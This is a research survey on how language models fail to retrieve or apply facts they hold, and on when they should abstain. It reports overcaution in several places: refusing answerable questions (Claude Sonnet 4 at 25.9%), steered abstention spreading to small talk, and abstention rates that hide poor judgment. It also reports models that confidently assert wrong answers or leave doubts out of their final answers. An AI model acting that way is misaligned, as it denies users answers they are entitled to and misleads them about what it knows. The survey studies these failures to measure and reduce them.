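Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, tested retrieval with single words. The experiment resembles the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person cannot produce a word but would recognize it and can often guess its first letter. The researchers gave six models 2,406 definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked for the word. They had reworded the definitions so that the models could not simply complete a memorized dictionary entry.

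Each model attempted each word 21 times, once always choosing the most probable next token and 20 times with random sampling. A word counted as a failure only if none of the 21 attempts gave an acceptable answer. The models failed on 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones, which came from a harder set.

The researchers then offered the word among four options, in four orders. They counted it as recognized if the model chose it at least three times, and as unrecognized if the model chose it at most once. Failures with recognized words outnumbered failures with unrecognized words by about 11 to 1 in English and 5 to 1 in Chinese.

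One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times, but it picked "unilateralism" from the four options in every order. When the researchers added that the word begins with "u", the model produced "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts. It never produced the word in another 20 attempts without the letter, or in 20 with a wrong letter. Xia and colleagues note that this case is unusually clean.

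Recognizing the right word is weak evidence that the model has it available, because the model may infer the right option from the definition. When the researchers replaced the correct word with a plausible wrong one, the models consistently chose the wrong one in 29–41% of the English cases. The main test was therefore whether the model could give the word's first letter, or in Chinese its first character.

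The model would have produced some words on a later attempt even without the cue, so Xia and colleagues compared the cue with 20 more attempts at the original question.

| Condition after 21 failures | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

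Giving the models the correct first letter raised the rate at which they produced the English word by 50 points. The gain was about the same for the 330 words whose definitions human annotators judged to fit only one answer, so the letter did more than indicate which of several good answers the researchers wanted. It also led the models to produce 49% of the English words they had failed to recognize in a multiple-choice test, compared with 63% of those they had recognized. Failing to recognize a word, like failing to produce it, therefore does not show that the model lacks it.

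### An unlocked memory or a narrower search

A first letter rules out most of the dictionary. The model may then search for any word that fits both the letter and the definition, even if it was not close to retrieving "unilateralism" before it was given the letter.

Xia and colleagues ran several tests to separate these explanations. In one, they gave the first letters of made-up words, and the models produced none of those words in 1,600 English cases. But the prompt asked for a real word, so the result would be the same if the letters only narrowed the search. In another test, they gave the first letter of a real word that was not the answer. The models produced that word in 14–21% of cases, compared with 53–73% for the correct word when given its first letter. But the correct word usually fits the definition better, so a narrower search would also favor it.

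The more telling comparison was limited to wrong words that fit the definition about as well as the right one. In English, the models still produced the correct word more often, 62% against 33%. But this result rests on just 44 definitions, and the margin of error puts the gap anywhere from 8 to 48 points. In Chinese, there was no clear difference. Xia and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell retrieval from a narrower search.

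The distinction matters for facts, though it may not matter much for vocabulary, since the model must have learned the word either way. A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without having learned anything about those Games. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) use this example in *On the Tip of the Tongue* to explain a control in their experiment. They gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer to factual questions, excluding one-token answers. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions.

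The control paired questions that called for the same type of answer, such as a location. The model received each question with the first token of its correct answer and, separately, with the first token of its partner's answer. The model had considered the two tokens about equally likely. Both tokens changed the model's answer about equally often, but the model completed the correct one more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore had some knowledge beyond what the cue supplied, but the signal is modest.

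Cues do not help with every kind of question. When Xia and colleagues tried first-letter cues on a set of capitals, chemical elements and two-digit multiplications, the correct cue recovered only 2.0% of the recognized failures, and a wrong cue recovered 1.3%. A multiplication may have no stored answer to retrieve. The two studies' cues also differ, since a token can contain several letters or a whole word. Xia and colleagues used only questions that a model had failed 21 times, while Sok and colleagues required only one wrong answer.

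### What a retrieval check would do

These experiments suggest a check that a system could run before it treats a fact as missing. The system would detect that the model has probably failed to retrieve an answer, let it reason for longer, try cues, and test the candidate answers. None of the studies combined these steps in a working system, but they give some idea of how well each would work.

A system can detect a failed search as long as it does not rely on the model's self-reports. Xia and colleagues compared several signals for distinguishing words a model failed to name from those it named successfully.

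| Signal | AUROC for failed against successful naming |
|---|---|
| Spread of the 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being correct | 0.72–0.84 |
| Probe of the activations before the answer | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if it would recognize the word | 0.52–0.70 |
| Stated confidence from 0 to 100, with a prompt to use the full range | 0.50–0.59 |

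The first two signals are the strongest but are available only after the model has answered. The signals partly reflect how hard the word is. The average failure rate of the other five models predicted failure better than any probe did, with an AUROC of 0.86–0.93.

It is much harder to tell whether a failed search could still succeed. After rejecting a model's wrong answer, Xia and colleagues let it reply with the word, "TOT" (tip of the tongue) if it felt that it knew the word but could not retrieve it, or "DK" if it did not know. The models replied "TOT" about equally often for words they could recognize and words they could not. In the "unilateralism" case, Qwen2.5-72B replied that it did not know the word. The computed signals did not reliably separate failures on recognizable words from failures on unrecognizable ones either. To find out whether the model can produce the answer, the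 system therefore has to keep trying.

The system should try longer reasoning next, because it needs no outside information. In the word experiment, prompting the model to think step by step recovered 31 percentage points more of the failed English words than plain retries with the same number of attempts, but only 6 points more of the failed Chinese words. Reasoning takes more time and computation, so the system should use it only for questions where the first signal suggests failure.

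Cues are harder to use in practice because the researchers took them from the correct answer, which a real system does not have. A system could instead try every possible first character, as Sok and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 8B and a set of 36 characters. The correct answer was among the resulting candidates for two-thirds of the questions, but letting the model choose the best one helped little. The model was usually more confident in the answer it produced from the correct first character than in most of the alternatives, but less confident than in its original wrong answer.

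The difficult part is therefore choosing between candidates. Asking the model to pick one is risky because it may select a plausible wrong answer if the right one is not on the list. Sok and colleagues suggest using outside evidence, such as retrieved documents. A candidate also gives the system something more specific to check. If Oasis is a candidate for the Boardwalk question, the system can look up where Oasis played its first gig or ask the model, since models tend to do better when asked in that direction.

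No fixed number of failures proves that a fact is missing. A word that a model produces in 10% of attempts has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of never appearing in 20 attempts. The system therefore needs a rule for when further attempts are no longer worthwhile. If it can search the web and the fact is public, looking it up will often take fewer resources than a long retrieval check. The check is most useful when the system has no search tool or needs a candidate answer to form a search query.

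## Wrong answers to questions the model can answer: the rephrasing tests

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", people readily answer "two", even though they know that Noah built the ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, or a semantic illusion, a term Erickson and Mattson used in 1981. These people could name Noah if asked who built the ark, but the question about Moses doesn't prompt them to use what they know.

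Language models make a comparable mistake when they misapply knowledge, answering a question wrongly in one wording or setting but correctly in another. The obvious check is to rephrase the question and see whether the answer changes. The comparison with people is loose because most of the questions in the experiments below, unlike the Moses question, contain no trap.

### One question asked 450 ways

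In October 2026, Kim and colleagues used rewording to sort the errors of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They asked the models short-answer trivia questions without a search tool. For each question, they used AI to write 30 paraphrases and checked that none contained a hint. They combined the paraphrases with three instructions, such as "Return a concise answer only", and five decoding settings, which control how much randomness goes into choosing each token. This gave 450 combinations per question (30 × 3 × 5).

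The researchers label only the questions that a model gets wrong in their original form. The label depends on what happens across all the variants:

- If at least one variant produces the correct answer, the error is misapplied knowledge (Kim and colleagues' "semantic illusion").
- If no variant produces the correct answer but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, the label is "expressed uncertainty".
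- If every answer is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, the error is persistent (their "confabulation").

Suppose a model, asked for the national animal of Greenland, answers "Arctic fox" instead of "polar bear". If it answers "polar bear" to even one of the 450 variants, it has misapplied its knowledge. If it never answers "polar bear" but replies "I don't know" at least once, the label is expressed uncertainty. If it names a wrong animal all 450 times, the error is persistent, even if the wrong animal varies.

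One correct answer is a low bar. In the median case of misapplied knowledge, only 17% of the paraphrases produced the correct answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Kim and colleagues tested whether the paraphrases had given the answers away by comparing how probable the correct answer A was under the paraphrase V and under the original question Q:

ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

The difference centered on zero for both misapplied knowledge and persistent errors, so the paraphrases added almost no information. This does not rule out luck, because a model that guesses among a few Arctic animals will probably name the polar bear at least once in 450 attempts.

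The label also depends on how many variants the researchers try. Another paraphrase can turn a persistent error into misapplied knowledge, but never the reverse. The share of persistent errors is therefore an upper limit on the share of errors that no rewording would correct. The labels settled at about ten paraphrases, where their agreement with the labels from all 30 was about 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

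### Permission to say "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues then added a fourth instruction, which was to give the most likely answer but say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table shows the breakdown of wrong answers with ten paraphrases.

| Label | Answer-only instructions | With permission to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Misapplied knowledge | 62% | 64% |
| Persistent error | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

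The models could produce the correct answer to more than 60% of the questions they had got wrong, whether or not the instructions allowed them to express uncertainty. Allowing it hardly changed this share, but it moved most of the persistent errors into the uncertain group. The models had been giving confident answers to questions on which they would express uncertainty when allowed to.

The models would not necessarily express doubt on 32% of their errors in normal use. A single "I don't know" among all the variants is enough for an error to get this label, just as a single correct answer is enough for it to count as misapplied knowledge.

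### Fourteen published methods

Kim and colleagues used the labels to test which errors existing methods catch and repair. They ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the original questions, without giving them the paraphrases or labels as input. Seven of the detectors rely on a measure of uncertainty. The table shows their average results. "Repaired" means the share of flagged errors that the methods turned into correct answers.

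| Result | Misapplied knowledge | Persistent error | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, answer-only labels | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Missed, labels with permission | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Repaired, answer-only labels | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Repaired, labels with permission | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

On average, the detectors missed 50.4% of the persistent errors that remained after the models had permission to express uncertainty. The detectors saw the same original questions in both cases, so they had not become worse. The permission had moved the easier cases into another group and left the 4% of errors that the models asserted under every condition. The miss rate varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

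These averages hide the pattern from the first section, in which verbal signals suit expressed uncertainty, agreement misapplied knowledge, and activations persistent errors. Verbal signals were the worst at detecting persistent errors, which contain no hedging. Only two to four methods used each kind of signal, and some used more than one, so the pattern needs confirmation.

Persistent errors were hard to repair. Three methods that supply external knowledge repaired about 20% of those they flagged, but methods that intervene while the model writes an answer or afterward repaired almost none. Kim and colleagues suggest that repair depends on whether the added material contains the missing fact.

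One objection is that persistent errors are hard to fix by definition, because an error counts as persistent only if no rewording fixes it. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in methods that don't reword anything, including some that work during decoding and some that use the model's internal states. This answers only part of the objection, because the label still selects the hardest questions, and any method that relies on the model's own knowledge should do worse on those.

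Few researchers check whether rewording would help before they add knowledge. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title. Of these, 15% passed the audit's filters on definition and uncertainty and also concluded that a fix needs new knowledge. Most of that group, 11% of the 91, had never tested whether the error disappeared under another phrasing, instruction or decoding setting. Yet when Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, 19 chose the availability of knowledge as an important way to classify errors.

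### Turning a right answer into a wrong one

Another way to find misapplied knowledge is to start with questions the model gets right and look for a prompt that makes it fail. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) did this with Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Earlier researchers had found that paraphrases can bring out both right and wrong answers, and that a model's activations can contain the correct answer while it writes a false one. In 2021, Evans and colleagues had proposed separating false answers from answers that contradict a model's own "beliefs". Simhi and colleagues wanted a way to label cases of misapplied knowledge for each model and to test whether the labels were right.

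They first asked each question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt. They counted the knowledge as present if all six answers were correct and absent if none were. They set aside the remaining questions, which made up less than 6% of each dataset.

Next, they asked the known questions again after priming text. One set of prompts told the model to be truthful. Others imitated a hesitant user, described a weak student who only needed to pass a test, or used ordinary instructions for an assistant. Between 4% and 14% of the known answers became wrong, depending on the model, the dataset and the type of prompt.

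Telling the models to be truthful did not prevent these errors. Llama normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate" and an unrelated example question, it answered "Arctic fox". Under a similar instruction, Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. The wording of the instruction may not be the only cause, because these prompts also contained one worked example instead of three.

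The errors were also specific to each model. When Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions both could answer, the overlap between their errors was only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means identical sets of errors. A list of such questions that Llama gets wrong is therefore of little use for testing Mistral.

### Steering as a test of the labels

To check whether they had separated present from absent knowledge, Simhi and colleagues used steering. They averaged the model's activations for correct answers (F) and for wrong ones (H), and then shifted the activations for a new question (E) in the direction of the correct answers:

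E′ = E + α(F − H)

The number α sets the strength of the shift. Steering gives the model no new facts, so it should help only when the model already knows the answer. It corrected up to 22% of the errors the model made when it knew the answer, but less than 8% of the errors it made when it didn't. On one of the datasets, the closest comparison was 13% to 7%.

This supports the labels for groups of questions, but not for individual ones. Steering failed on most errors in both groups, so a failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. The few successes in the "absent" group suggest that a model can give six wrong answers in a row and still have the fact, which is consistent with the retrieval experiments in the previous section.

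### Confident errors despite knowledge

Simhi and colleagues also sorted errors by how certain the model was, which gives four types.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge present | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Knowledge absent | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The researchers focused on certainty misalignment, where a model confidently gives a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and the agreement in meaning between sampled answers. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on questions the models could answer still counted as certain. The larger Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9B version.

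These errors are hard for a self-check to catch because a model asked the same primed question ten times may answer "Arctic fox" every time, and that agreement looks like knowledge. Methods that decline to answer when certainty is low performed well on errors in general but much worse on this group. A probe of the activations was more consistent. Simhi and colleagues trained a probe mostly on confident errors, which improved the score on this group by 1 to 5 percentage points over existing methods, but many of these errors still went undetected.

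### Why the two tests disagree

Both tests look for knowledge that a model has but does not use, yet they can label the same error differently. Kim and colleagues start with a wrong answer and look for a right one, while Simhi and colleagues start with six right answers and look for a wrong one. The table applies both tests to some possible patterns of answers.

| Pattern of answers | Rewording test | Priming test |
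|---|---|---|
| All six answers to the plain question are wrong, but 5 of 30 paraphrases produce the right one | Misapplied knowledge | Knowledge absent |
| The plain question always produces the right answer, but the primed one does not | No error to label | Error despite knowledge |
| Three of six answers to the plain question are right | Misapplied knowledge, if the original answer was wrong | Set aside |
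| The model always replies "I don't know" | Expressed uncertainty | Knowledge absent |

How common the problem appears depends heavily on the test. In the rewording test, 62% of wrong answers came from misapplied knowledge. A rough calculation from Simhi and colleagues' counts for Llama, using the ordinary assistant prompts, suggests that only 5–10% of wrong answers were errors despite knowledge. The models and questions differ somewhat, but so does the standard for deciding that a model knows an answer. In the rewording test, one success in hundreds of attempts is enough, while in the priming test one failure in six rules it out. WikiProfile uses a third standard, with separate questions for storage and recall.

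The rewording label is more useful for a system that has to decide what to do next, because it means that some way of asking gets the correct answer. The stricter label is better for studying what goes wrong inside the model, because it includes fewer lucky guesses.

### Easy questions for current models

Both studies used small open models well behind the current ones. Larger systems still make errors of this kind, but fewer of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 recent models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture or following a simple rule. The Google team wrote 136 families of four closely related questions and asked each question six times.

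Their main score is the chance that a model gets 16 answers in a row right, four for each question in a family. If c of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. Multiplying this for the four questions gives the family's score. Six right answers give 15/15, or 1, but five give only 5/15. A single mistake in 24 answers therefore cuts the family's score to a third.

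GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of single answers correct and a score of 92.4% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0% on the same two measures. Yet almost every model correctly answered at least one question in nearly every family. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family, it usually had trouble with only one question and answered the other three correctly every time.

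This resembles misapplied knowledge, but the test does not isolate it. The related questions are not strict paraphrases, because they can change a name, the order of the clauses, the layout of a picture or even the correct answer. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects, and not from failing to use a fact. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, which asking again would not fix.

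In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of an altered riddle or accepted a false premise. These errors were the closest match to the Moses illusion. An AI judge assigned the causes, so the shares are approximate. People made similar mistakes during the test's development. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the scores don't measure how often these models fail in ordinary use. Longer reasoning can fix some kinds of inconsistency. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort increased its strict score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on visual tasks rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

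*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examines more everyday questions. The charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and had people assess the answers to 22 of them, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

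A chatbot's answer changing from one day to the next is weaker evidence of misapplied knowledge than its answer changing between paraphrases, because the company may have updated the chatbot or a web search may have returned different pages. Full Fact also found errors that a consistency check could miss because a chatbot could repeat them every time. Some chatbots gave outdated information as current or presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied across the UK.

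### What a consistency check costs

Kim and colleagues recommend about ten paraphrases with little or no randomness. A system that followed this advice would write the paraphrases, produce about 11 answers instead of one, and compare them. That is practical for an important question but takes a lot of computation for every sentence of a long report, especially if the model reasons at length before each answer.

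Rewording only the questions on which the model seems unsure would save effort, but it would miss the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found. Readers are least likely to question these errors.

Choosing the right answer is harder than finding a disagreement. Kim and colleagues had an answer key, while a working system has only the conflicting answers. If each paraphrase has a 17% chance of producing the correct answer, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten will do so is about 84% (1 − 0.83¹⁰). At 13% per paraphrase, it is about 75%. But in either case most of the answers will usually be wrong, and if the wrong answers agree, a majority vote will select the error. Rephrasing can reveal a problem and supply candidate answers, but the system needs other evidence to choose between them.

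Disagreement can also be a false alarm. Kim and colleagues give a question no error label if the model gets the original wording right, even if it fails on many paraphrases, so their labels don't show how many correct answers the check would flag. The priming test suggests the number is not trivial, since up to 14% of answers that had been right in all six tries became wrong under another prompt.

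Given the priming results, it would also make sense to put at least some of the paraphrases to the model in a fresh context, with only the information needed to understand the question. If an earlier part of the conversation has pushed the model toward "Arctic fox", a paraphrase in the same conversation may not reduce that influence.

Kim and colleagues advise trying other phrasings before adding external knowledge. This makes sense when search is slow, expensive or unavailable. But in their comparison, methods that added knowledge also corrected more of the errors in which a model misapplied what it knew than methods that intervened while the model wrote its answer or afterward. If one quick search can settle the question, a system has little reason to try ten other phrasings first.

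## Questions with no available answer: invented entities, later events and gaps in documents

Rewording a question helps only if the model has an answer to find. It has none when the question is about a person who does not exist, an event after training ended or a figure missing from the supplied document, or when the question assumes something false. The model should then correct the question, search or decline.

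A model's confidence in its answer is a poor guide to whether the question can be answered. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that, in five small open models, the signal that separated answerable from unanswerable questions was different from the one that separated right answers from wrong ones. A self-check therefore has to examine the question and the evidence as well as the answer.

### 3,000 questions with the answer out of reach

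Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote 750 questions for each of four situations. The last column shows how often the models gave a correct answer without hedging.

| Category | Why the answer should be unavailable | Correct, unhedged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | The person, organization, place, concept or work does not exist | 0% by design |
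| Later event | It happened after the model's training data ended | 4.8% |
| Obscure fact | It is true, but training data probably rarely mention it | 23.6% |
| Withheld value | A redaction mark replaces the answer in a supplied document | 0% by design |

The researchers fixed these conditions, the scoring rules and the weights before they collected any responses. They did not test what each model knew.

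An ordinary accuracy test gives no credit for either an invented answer or an "I don't know". Şenol and colleagues instead sort responses into abstentions, hedged answers, unhedged right answers and unhedged wrong answers. They then compute three scores. Restraint (R) is the share of abstentions and hedges. Avoidance of falsehood (F) is 1 minus the share of unhedged wrong answers. Calibration (C) is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, over unhedged answers only. The total is

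0.30R + 0.45F + 0.25C

This formula gives an abstention more credit than a correct answer. An abstention counts toward both R and F, which have a combined weight of 0.75, while an unhedged correct answer counts only toward F, which has a weight of 0.45. This suits questions about invented people, which have no correct answer, but it is odd for questions about obscure facts, which the models could often answer correctly.

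The main analysis covers 14 models, including four Claude models from Anthropic, three OpenAI models, DeepSeek V4 and Gemma 4 31B. All ran without search or reasoning, so the results don't show how current reasoning models perform in normal use. Total scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet, and the four Claude models took the top four places.

Model totals varied most on invented entities, from 0.11 to 0.93. The average was lowest on obscure facts, at 0.40, and highest on withheld values, at 0.68. Models that did well on invented entities also tended to do well on later events and obscure facts, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 between these categories. None of the three showed a detectable correlation with withheld values. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented entities and first on withheld values, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented entities and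 eleventh on withheld values. Fourteen models are too few to establish that the two abilities are independent, but a model that doesn't make up details about an invented person may still miss a gap in a document.

For 259 of the documents, the researchers also restored the missing value. The models declined to answer in 96.6% of cases when the value was missing and answered correctly in 99.2% when it was present, so they were responding to the gap and not refusing everything. However, the redaction mark makes the gap unusually easy to see, while most real documents omit the information without marking it.

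### How far the test is purely behavioral

The paper's subtitle describes the measure as "fully behavioral" and "non-cognitive". Every score comes from what the models write, so the method works on closed commercial models and requires no theory of their inner workings. Şenol and colleagues also interpret the scores as "epistemic honesty", which requires further assumptions.

The model plainly had the answers to many of the obscure facts, contrary to the assumption that it lacked them. A high score also doesn't always show why a model declined. A model that declined every question would get full marks for R and F, and only the withheld values had a matching set of answerable questions to rule this out. For invented entities, a high score could mean that the model recognized the fake name or that it was generally cautious.

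The confidence ratings are also hard to interpret. Models were instructed to report 0 if they gave no answer, but they did so after only 7% to 80% of abstentions, depending on the model. Some reported nearly full confidence, perhaps because they were rating their decision to decline. Şenol and colleagues therefore left abstentions out of the calibration score.

Finally, the fixed set of rules that sorted the responses made many mistakes. Two people independently labeled 560 responses and agreed closely (0.91, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The rules' agreement with the final human labels was only 0.41, or 0.67 for the simpler distinction between holding back and answering. The rules understated how often models held back by about 14 percentage points on average, and by less for Claude models than for others. Claude models still ranked in the top four places under the human labels, so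 the broad ranking is more credible than the exact scores.

### When a document makes the answer worse

Many systems search for documents and add them to the context before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask whether those documents contain enough to answer the question. They call the context sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it.

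A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is insufficient if it doesn't name the laboratory. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille would settle it.

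Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro this definition and one worked example, and its judgments matched human judgments on 93% of 115 difficult cases. The model did not see the correct answers, so a system can run this check before it answers.

The researchers then compared models with and without documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents answered some of the questions. But Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The documents may not explain the whole increase, because the questions with insufficient documents may have been harder.

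Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may make a model more confident. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, related but incorrect sentences had this effect.

Declining whenever the documents fall short would be too strict. The larger models were still right on 35–62% of such questions, mostly, the researchers believe, because they already knew the answer. Others were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess, or questions where the documents supplied one missing link. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label s (1 or 0) with the model's own estimate c that its answer was correct:

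P(error) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁s + b₂c))

The system used three coefficients, fitted to past answers, to estimate the risk of error, and it declined to answer when that risk passed a chosen threshold. Adding the sufficiency label to confidence raised Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered by over 10% on one dataset, at the most cautious settings. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. On another dataset, where Gemma got only 18.4% right overall, the label did not improve accuracy over confidence alone.

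These models date from 2024, and later work has mainly refined the definition. *CLADE* (2026) points out that the yes-or-no label groups passages that narrow down the answer with passages that offer no help. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests questions that the documents only partly cover, where a model should answer some parts and decline the rest.

A document can be sufficient and still wrong, because the definition requires only a plausible answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a believable false one. Telling small models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A sufficiency check would pass such a passage, so the system needs another source to detect the error.

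### Does reasoning training weaken abstention?

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that training models to reason often made them worse at noticing that a question lacks something, even though reasoning before answering gives them more opportunity to notice. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets on unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing facts and unclear intent. One example gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose, without giving the dog's weight.

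To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when they should have, and did worse even on mathematics, where they were otherwise stronger. Their reasoning often included doubts that were missing from their final answers. The researchers suspect that the training rewarded definite answers. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

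*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) supports this. In tests of six newer model families, reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than both the ordinary versions and people. The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but kept reasoning anyway. Training four small models with a reward that penalized reasoning past that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

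The effect does not extend to every kind of faulty question. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), turning on reasoning raised Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on false claims from 74.7% to 80.0% when the question was neutral, and from 36.5% to 55.2% when the question most strongly assumed the claim was true. The difference may be because a model can reason its way to a fact that contradicts a false claim, but not to missing information such as a dog's weight.

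The model-ranking site Arena describes a test of 100 nonsense questions built from real technical terms. The share of questions that models clearly objected to ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 model configurations, and more reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, although it was also one of the three judges, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%. The wide range suggests that how developers train a model matters more than how long it reasons.

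### Premise, date, evidence

The studies suggest a sequence of checks, although none of them tested it as a whole.

| Check | Question | Response to a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Does the thing exist, and is what the question assumes true? | Correct the question if evidence contradicts it; search if the premise is merely unfamiliar |
| Date | Could the answer have changed since training ended? | Search, or give the older answer with its date |
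| Evidence | Do the documents and reliable memory settle the answer? | Search again, answer the part they cover, or decline |

The self-check starts with the question's premise because a false premise can make all the later steps look sound. In an example from *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), a passage reports that many key Labour figures did not return to the Scottish Parliament, and the question asks which party had many key figures who did return. A small model, Ministral 3B, answered anyway. "Labour" fits the topic and appears in the passage, so it could easily pass a check for relevant evidence.

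Models also seem to detect missing information more readily than false information that fills the gap. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) tested four models on arithmetic problems with an unsupported premise added. All four objected much less often when the premise made the problem solvable. Accepting a premise that a user has stated can be reasonable, but doing so is risky when the premise comes from a search result or another AI system.

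A model may never have learned about a real person, so an unfamiliar name does not prove that the person is invented. If the model has not run a search, "I can't confirm that this person exists" is a safer answer than "this person does not exist".

The date check needs today's date and the date the model's training data ends. Accurate models need this check too. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy tended to abstain less on questions whose answers had changed since training. The evidence check comes last because the first two checks may trigger a search that changes the context. Even after the evidence check, a model may ignore the document and answer from memory.

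### The cost of refusing good questions

Each check will sometimes keep the model from answering a question it could have answered. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of questions even though the documents were sufficient to answer them. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that getting better at rejecting false premises consistently reduced accuracy on questions with true premises, because the fact-checking step often rejected premises it could not verify.

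The balance between false-premise questions caught and sound questions wrongly rejected depends on how common false premises are. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions have a false premise, and a check catches 80% of them but also rejects 10% of the sound questions. The check would stop 40 questions with false premises and 95 sound ones.

General caution is even less selective. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that steered models' activations toward abstaining. This worked on unanswerable questions, but it also raised abstention on small talk from 8–14% to 64–90%. One model answered "Hey man, what's up?" by objecting that there was no earlier conversation.

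A high abstention rate can hide poor judgment. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They then replaced the correct answer with another wrong one.

| Model | Abstained with the correct answer listed | Abstained with it removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
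| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Across all eight models, removing the answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as an error, which is harsh, because abstaining is reasonable when a model would otherwise have to guess. Also, no expert checked the questions. Still, Astra's 74% looks much less impressive beside its 63%.

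Developers can set the price of declining during training. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give 1 point for success, 0 for an error and c for declining, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds c. Training directly on these points sometimes produced a model that always declined. They instead maximized

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

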